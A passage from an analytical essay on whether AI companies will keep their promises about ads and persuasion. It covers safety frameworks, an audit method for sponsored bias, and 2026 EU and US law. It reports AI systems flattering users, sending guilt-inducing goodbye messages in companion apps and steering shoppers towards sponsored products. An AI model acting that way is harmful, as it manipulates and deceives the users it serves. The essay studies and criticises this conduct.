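| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
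| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Every company reported what its models can do, which is unsurprising because such reports are close to advertising. Giving a safety team the power to delay a product is expensive. The pattern looks like that of the payday lenders' charter, where firms kept the promises that cost them least. But cost doesn't explain everything, since helping citizens understand AI would be cheap for companies this size.

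Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The next lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report problems.

The scores measure published evidence, not conduct. A company with excellent security would get zero if it published nothing about it, and there are decent reasons to keep security details private. The companies had also mostly not promised to publish proof. Some of the scoring was generous. Meta got its point for protecting children because it worked with two child safety organisations, and Wang and colleagues gave such points even when a company's other actions worked against the same goal. They also couldn't tell whether a company had acted because of the commitments or would have done so anyway.

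None of the 30 items covers whether a company's AI manipulates its users, so OpenAI's 83% is weak evidence about whether it will keep its advertising promises, though it suggests the company takes public commitments more seriously than most. Later assessments are even broader. In summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, graded seven AI companies on safety, and the highest grade was Anthropic's C+.

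### Persuasion in the safety frameworks

Several AI companies also publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI's first version, from December 2023, tracked four kinds of risk, including persuasion. OpenAI said it wouldn't release a model that still scored "high" on any of them with safeguards in place.

OpenAI did test its models for persuasion. In one test, it compared their arguments with those people had written on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. In another, one model tried to talk a second model into handing over money. OpenAI rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion in August 2024. By early 2025 it put its models between the 80th and 90th percentile of the human writers, and said it would treat anything above the 95th as clearly superhuman.

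In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. It said it would handle the risk through its Model Spec, by banning the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and by investigating misuse such as covert influence operations. The new framework covers only severe harms that OpenAI can measure and that happen instantly or can't be undone.

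That's a defensible way to draw the line, since changing people's minds takes time and is very different from helping someone build a biological weapon. But the replacement rules are weaker against profitable manipulation. The political ban and the investigations restrict what OpenAI's customers do with its models. Only the Model Spec restricts how ChatGPT treats its users, and a poor result against it doesn't automatically block a release, whereas reaching the old threshold would have. OpenAI dropped the persuasion category nine months before it announced adverts, which gave it more reason to want persuasive products. There's no evidence that the two decisions were connected.

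Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, saying that this put into practice its research on how generative AI manipulates people. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale.

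Google deserves some credit for adding a test that no law required, but the test probably won't restrain Google's own sales. If a chatbot persuaded ten million people to pay $7 too much for printer ink, they would lose $70m in total, but a safety team wouldn't call any one person's loss severe. Google also set the threshold, runs the tests and can remove the category, as OpenAI did.

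## What does the record predict for AI companies' promises?

AI companies' promises about persuasion are too new to have much of a record. OpenAI began selling adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026, and Google added manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. Older industries' codes are therefore the best guide to which promises AI companies will keep. The table scores four kinds of promise on the seven conditions that seemed to help those codes hold. A "yes" again counts in the promise's favour.

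| Promise | Cheap | Visible | Penalty | Covers rivals | Law | No way round | Fixed words | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label adverts and keep them apart from answers | Part | Yes | Part | No | Yes | No | Part | Kept to the letter |
| Don't let advertisers influence answers | No | No | No | No | Part | No | Part | No proven breach, some drift |
| Don't exploit emotion or attachment | No | Part | Part | No | Part | No | No | Often broken |
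| Show no adverts at all | Yes | Yes | Part | No | Part | Part | Yes | Kept, or openly dropped |

These scores are judgements, like the earlier ones. The odds below are rougher still, and they all run to the end of 2028.

### Labelled adverts

OpenAI's *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT ads* describes the adverts as "always clearly labeled and separate" from the answers. Anyone with a free account can check this on screen, just as any viewer could tell whether a bookmaker had advertised at half-time. There is perhaps an 80% chance that OpenAI will still keep this promise at the end of 2028. The main risk is that the company will openly change the promise, because adverts inside the answers would probably sell more.

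Like the bookmakers, OpenAI can keep its promise and still persuade people elsewhere. Something similar has happened on TikTok. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) describes an audit with six test accounts, some posing as adults and some as minors. An adult account interested in fitness received 301 formal adverts, and the matching minor's account received none. But the minors' accounts still received promotional videos that weren't properly disclosed as adverts, and these closely matched each account's interests.

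In ChatGPT, the persuasion will probably move into Sponsored Agents, the business-run chatbots users can talk to after clicking an advert. Smartly, an advertising technology firm, already runs a similar format on Meta's platforms and claims it produces five times as many sales as basic adverts, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI and Smartly partnership is a glimpse at the future of ChatGPT ads*. The true figure may be lower because Smartly sells the format, but OpenAI has since partnered with the firm.

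Researchers are also working out how to fit adverts into the answers themselves. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected 18,576 human judgements on adverts placed in chatbot replies, including which version flowed more naturally and which advert people would be more likely to click. A company that wanted to drop its promise could build on this research.

This forecast is too optimistic if OpenAI puts paid text into ChatGPT's own answers by 2028. It is too pessimistic if Sponsored Agents remain a small part of OpenAI's business, or if OpenAI makes them follow the same rules on manipulation as ChatGPT and lets outsiders check that they do.

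### Answers that advertisers can't influence

This promise is easier to keep because OpenAI's advertising system is separate from its answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that information flows from the chat to the adverts, so OpenAI would have to build a connection in the other direction before a sponsor could change an answer.

An AI company would also find it hard to sell favourable answers in secret. OpenAI had more than 100,000 advertisers by October, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. To do this with many of them, it would have to tell them that better mentions were for sale, and one of them would probably tell a journalist.

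An AI company is more likely to drift gradually from its promise than to make a secret deal with an advertiser. Suppose OpenAI tests two versions of ChatGPT that users like equally, and one recommends products more decisively and earns 3% more from adverts. If OpenAI chooses that version, advertising money has influenced the answers, although no advertiser asked for anything. OpenAI could say it had kept its promise, because no sponsor got special treatment.

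ChatGPT is already unusually decisive when it recommends products. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) put 117 real shopping questions to several AI products. ChatGPT stated a personal preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of the responses where it recommended products, compared with 7% for Google's Gemini. The study doesn't show that adverts caused this, and some shoppers surely prefer a straight answer. But it does show that the style of recommendations can vary widely without anybody calling them adverts.

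There is perhaps an 85% chance that nobody will publish proof by the end of 2028 that a sponsor bought better treatment in ChatGPT's answers. The chance that advertising revenue will have had no effect on the answers by then is lower, perhaps about 50%. An independent test that found no effect across several versions of the model would suggest that the second estimate is too low, and a leaked sales pitch offering sponsors better mentions would show that it is too high.

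### Emotion and attachment

AI companies' promise not to exploit people's feelings looks most like payday lenders' promise to freeze charges, which most lenders broke. Both require a company to give up money from the customers who are least able to leave. The AI promise is also vaguer, since lenders could hardly argue about what "freeze" meant, but a company that runs a companion app can call a guilt-inducing goodbye part of its character's personality.

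*Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) describes work on auditing language models for persuasion as "practically non-existent". The best test so far is De Freitas and colleagues' count of manipulative replies to users' goodbyes, which covered six apps.

Large general-purpose companies will probably do better than companion apps, because they earn less from any one user's affection and have more to lose from a scandal. Children will probably get better protection than adults, because several American states now have laws about them. There is perhaps an 80% chance that a repeat of the goodbye test in 2028 would still find manipulative messages to adults in most leading companion apps. If the average rate of these messages fell from 37% to below 5% with no law requiring it, the forecast and much of the reasoning behind it would be badly wrong.

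### Advert-free pledges

Anthropic's promise to keep adverts out of Claude has better prospects, because it is cheap, clearly worded and fairly easy to check.

The American distillers' ban on television adverts had similar strengths and collapsed within a year after one company broke it. Anthropic's pledge to keep Claude free of adverts shouldn't collapse that way, because its rivals already show adverts and not having them is a selling point for Claude. But Anthropic could drop the pledge quickly, without having to persuade a trade association.

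Claude has perhaps a 75% chance of still being free of adverts at the end of 2028. If Anthropic ends its pledge, it will probably announce the change, because hiding adverts would be riskier than admitting to them. A cheaper plan with adverts would clearly breach the pledge, while a commission on purchases that Claude makes for users would be a subtler breach, because Anthropic could argue that a commission isn't an advert.

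### Where the comparison breaks

AI companies differ from payday lenders and whisky makers in ways that could make these forecasts wrong in either direction.

Only a few companies run the most popular chatbots, which should help because each bears more of the legal risk it creates. But in the penalty example at the start, even two firms cheated when nobody penalised them, and the cigarette code failed with only nine big manufacturers. Having few big chatbot companies also helps less with companion apps, which are cheap to build on another company's model.

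Chatbot companies can also keep a written record of nearly everything their product tells customers, which a telemarketer in 1990 couldn't. A regulator could search millions of these conversations for messages that make users feel guilty about leaving, but getting access would be difficult. Inspectors found out how payday lenders pushed rollovers because the lenders needed a licence and had to open their files. Users also have good reasons not to want officials reading their chats, so an inspector would need anonymised samples. The company can use the same records to learn which users are easiest to influence.

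Customers can also switch more easily than payday borrowers could. A borrower who needed a rollover was stuck with one lender, but a ChatGPT user can open Gemini or Claude in a minute. This gives companies a real incentive to avoid obvious manipulation. The incentive works poorly when people don't notice the manipulation, as with the chatbot that steered shoppers towards sponsored books. Switching is also harder for a user whose assistant remembers two years of conversations. And customers sometimes push companies the wrong way, as when some of those who protested in August 2025 wanted the more flattering model back.

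Business buyers are a better check, because a bank that buys AI for 10,000 staff can test it and write its demands into the contract, much as supermarkets police African farms. But ChatGPT's Enterprise version has no adverts, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT ads debut as agencies test influence over clicks*, so the customers best equipped to investigate the version with adverts have little reason to do so. Some business buyers also want persuasion. A retailer that rents a shopping assistant may be pleased if it persuades customers to buy a more expensive kettle.

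AI companies' promises seem less likely to hold than the older record suggests, because chats are private. AT&T could complain about T-Mobile's adverts because it could see them, but nobody except the user sees what a chatbot told them about phone contracts. Companies that care how often ChatGPT recommends them can partly make up for this by running their own tests, and a hotel that suddenly vanished from the answers would have a motive to complain. But it would struggle to prove anything, because the answers change so much anyway.

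Finally, a chatbot can change every month, so a clean audit in March may be a poor guide to the model users get in June. A bookmaker's logo, by contrast, stays on a sleeve all season. OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o three days after its full release, whereas the ASA allows itself 115 working days for a formal investigation. Fast updates also let a company fix a problem quickly once somebody finds it.

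### What it would take to catch a biased answer

Suppose ChatGPT would normally recommend a hotel in 20% of conversations about where to stay in Santa Fe, and an auditor suspects that the hotel's sponsorship has raised this to 25%. That would be a large commercial effect, because 50,000 more people would get the recommendation for every million who ask.

The auditor holds one set of conversations with the sponsorship switched on and another with it switched off, then compares the two rates. They will differ a little by luck even if the sponsorship does nothing, as two runs of 100 coin tosses rarely produce the same number of heads. The auditor therefore has to decide how often to risk two kinds of mistake:

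- At 5% significance, the auditor would wrongly report a difference in 5% of audits where sponsorship had no effect.
- At 80% power, the auditor would detect a real rise from 20% to 25% in 80% of audits and miss it in the other 20%.

Statisticians turn these choices into the numbers 1.96 and 0.84, which come from the bell curve. The number of conversations needed in each group is then:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ (0.25 − 0.20)² ≈ 1,090

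The middle bracket measures how much the two rates vary by chance, and the last is the square of the effect size. With 1,090 conversations in each group, chance typically moves the measured gap between the rates by about 1.8 percentage points. The auditor reports a bias only if the measured gap is more than 1.96 times that, or about 3.5 points. If the true gap is five points, the measured gap will exceed 3.5 points about 80% of the time.

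An auditor with only 100 conversations in each group would miss the bias about six times in seven. Because the effect is squared, small biases are very expensive to detect:

| Rate without sponsorship | Rate with sponsorship | Conversations needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | about 290 |
| 20% | 25% | about 1,090 |
| 20% | 22% | about 6,500 |
| 20% | 21% | about 25,600 |

A company that wanted to cheat could therefore protect itself by cheating only slightly.

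Researchers have already held 127,000 conversations with ChatGPT to study its adverts, so volume isn't the main obstacle to an audit. Testing 100,000 advertisers separately, at 2,180 conversations each, would take 218 million conversations, which is far too many. But an auditor could pool a sample of sponsors and test whether sponsored products in general do better while their campaigns are running. This would need far fewer conversations, though it could miss an AI company that favoured only its few biggest advertisers.

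Access is harder because the auditor has to use the same ChatGPT that consumers use, not the API, which lets software developers send questions directly to the model. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent identical questions to both within a fraction of a second of each other, and on average only 12% of the websites cited by either one appeared in both. They collected the consumer answers with automated browsers, a fresh profile for each question and internet connections in Dutch homes, which took a lot of work.

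They also asked each question three times, and ChatGPT's recommended products overlapped by only about 18% between repeats. Two answers that each named five phones would typically share one or two. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. Even so, a single screenshot of a suspicious recommendation is very weak evidence.

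The auditor must also be able to switch the sponsorship on and off, but OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* states that its own system "controls all delivery decisions". Ideally, OpenAI would withhold a sponsor's campaign from a random half of the test conversations. Without OpenAI's help, an auditor could recruit a real advertiser and have it run its campaign on randomly chosen days. That would be a decent test, but the model might change in the meantime, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that ChatGPT doesn't tell logged-out users which model is answering them.

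Neither design would catch a bias that OpenAI had trained into the model. To find that, the auditor would need to see how OpenAI trains the model and chooses between versions, including whether advertising revenue counts in the decision, and no outsider can see this now.

Other researchers should also be able to repeat the audit. *Just Ask for a Table* tried to reproduce an earlier experiment on sponsored recommendations from its published description and concluded that this was harder than it sounded. An auditor who accuses a company of bias should therefore publish the exact questions and all the answers.

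### The law in December 2026

European law will soon give auditors some of this access. On 31 August the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties this brings.

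Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that OpenAI will have to undergo independent audits, give approved researchers data on serious risks, and publish a searchable record of its adverts. An auditor could use that record to check whether ChatGPT recommended a hotel more often once the hotel's advertising campaign started.

The designation rests on the 159.1 million Europeans who use ChatGPT's search function, though, and it may not cover chats that don't search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for including the rest of the chatbot as a related system, but the Commission hasn't settled this. Emotional manipulation is more likely when someone tells ChatGPT about their divorce, which might not trigger a search, than when they ask for a hotel, which probably would.

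Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that uses deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, or that exploits their age, disability or poverty. The maximum fine is 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. For OpenAI, that would be about $3.5bn at its current rate of revenue, which is more than its adverts bring in.

But the ban applies only if the manipulation causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that talks someone into a payday loan might cause that much harm, but one that gets them to overpay by $7 for printer ink wouldn't. The ban also covers harm to groups, so a regulator could try to argue that $7 from each of ten million people adds up to significant harm. The EU amended the Act in June 2026, delaying some duties and adding bans on AI-generated intimate deepfakes and child abuse material, according to ALFIE's *EU AI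 Act implementation*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes the changes as keeping the law's main provisions.

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models. Independent experts wrote it for the Commission, so it isn't an industry code in the usual sense. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signing gives companies a recognised way to show that they are obeying the AI Act, which also binds those that refuse to sign. This solves the free-rider problem better than most older codes did.

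The code lists harmful manipulation among the risks that makers of the most powerful models must assess. Like Google's own threshold, this category mainly covers influence over large populations or important decisions, and each company sets the level of risk it will accept, so the code is unlikely to stop a chatbot from overselling everyday products. Enforcement has started with other problems. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

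In the United States, the main federal law that gives AI companies' promises some legal force is the ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which the FTC enforces. If OpenAI tells users that adverts don't influence answers but secretly lets them, the FTC could treat the promise as a deceptive claim. But OpenAI could avoid this by announcing the change before making it.

The penalties are also small. In August 2026, Cox Media Group and two other firms agreed to pay a total of $930,000 over false claims about an AI marketing service called "Active Listening" (FTC, 2026). ChatGPT's adverts earned that much in about eight hours, at the $1bn annual rate OpenAI reported that month. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can fine one that breaks a settlement.

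The FTC has proposed a policy that could make hidden steering easier to punish. As Fentonmiller (2026) describes in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, the policy would treat a developer as probably deceiving people if it steers its model towards aims that users don't expect. Favouring an undisclosed sponsor would seem to count.

But Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports that the proposal warns companies against altering their models' answers to comply with state AI laws. A company could then face a federal case for obeying a state law. Fentonmiller, who opposes the proposal, argues that it identifies no deceived consumer and ignores the constitutional protection of speech. The speech argument is weaker for paid recommendations, because American courts protect advertising less than other speech.

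The FTC also subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in October, but about safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

States have moved faster on companion chatbots. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count 12 states with laws on them. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in force, and the other nine start in 2027. Most of the requirements are that companies tell users they are talking to an AI, protect children and respond properly to users in crisis.

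A second New York law comes much closer to banning profitable manipulation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It prohibits 12 kinds of "unsafe" companion features for users under 18. Brinsa (2026) reports in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* that these include simulated emotions and flattery, and that the sponsor's memo describes chatbots that act sad when children try to leave. He also thinks the law could cover general-purpose assistants, and that companies will have to treat every user as a child until they have evidence otherwise.

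Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that New York's attorney general can sue companies that break the law and that a court could shut the chatbot down. For a companion app, a shutdown is a far bigger threat than expulsion from a trade association. California will require chatbot developers to assess the risks to children and submit to an independent audit.

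These laws give adults much less protection, and some may not survive because President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI. Eight states sued OpenAI in October under ordinary consumer protection law, accusing it of harming children and deceiving adults. That case could make company records public, as the tobacco lawsuits did, although lawsuits take years.

In November a leaked draft showed that the EU was planning to ban ten manipulative online designs, according to Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026). Older industry codes suggest that companies will make their best promises while the ban is still a draft.

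### Could AI companies write a joint code?

One weakness of the current promises is that each binds only the company that made it. A joint code would remove that weakness, but competition law would allow some versions and could block others.

A rule against secretly taking money for recommendations would probably be safe from antitrust challenge. It would make customers better informed without limiting what anybody could sell, like the advertising industry's existing rules against misleading claims. A joint limit on the number of adverts in each chat would be riskier, because it would resemble the American broadcasters' limits on commercials, which the Justice Department attacked for raising prices. A joint promise to have no adverts could be riskier still, because companies might cut back their free versions at the same time, and an agreement that leaves customers paying more looks a lot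 like a cartel.

The companies have a new reason to be nervous about joint agreements. In September, users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, for publicly agreeing to slow down AI development, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. That case is about safety and may fail, but it shows that even a publicly announced agreement with a respectable purpose can get its members sued.

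AI companies have asked for an exemption from competition law so that they can coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration has criticized the request as an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. An exemption would be hard to justify for a code on manipulation, since the safest version of the code wouldn't need one.

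Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room to cooperate on safety than the debate suggests. For example, they could ask the Justice Department for its opinion in advance, as the cigarette companies did before writing their code. But approval wouldn't make an AI code any good, as the cigarette code showed.

Enforcement would be the hardest part of a code to defend in court. A trade association could safely publish the names of companies that broke the code, but heavy fines or an agreement to cut off an offender would risk a lawsuit. App stores could do more. Apple didn't need its rivals' agreement when it made iPhone apps ask permission to track people, and it could similarly refuse companion apps whose characters make users feel guilty for leaving. Google could do the same on Android, although it would be policing competitors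 of its own chatbot.
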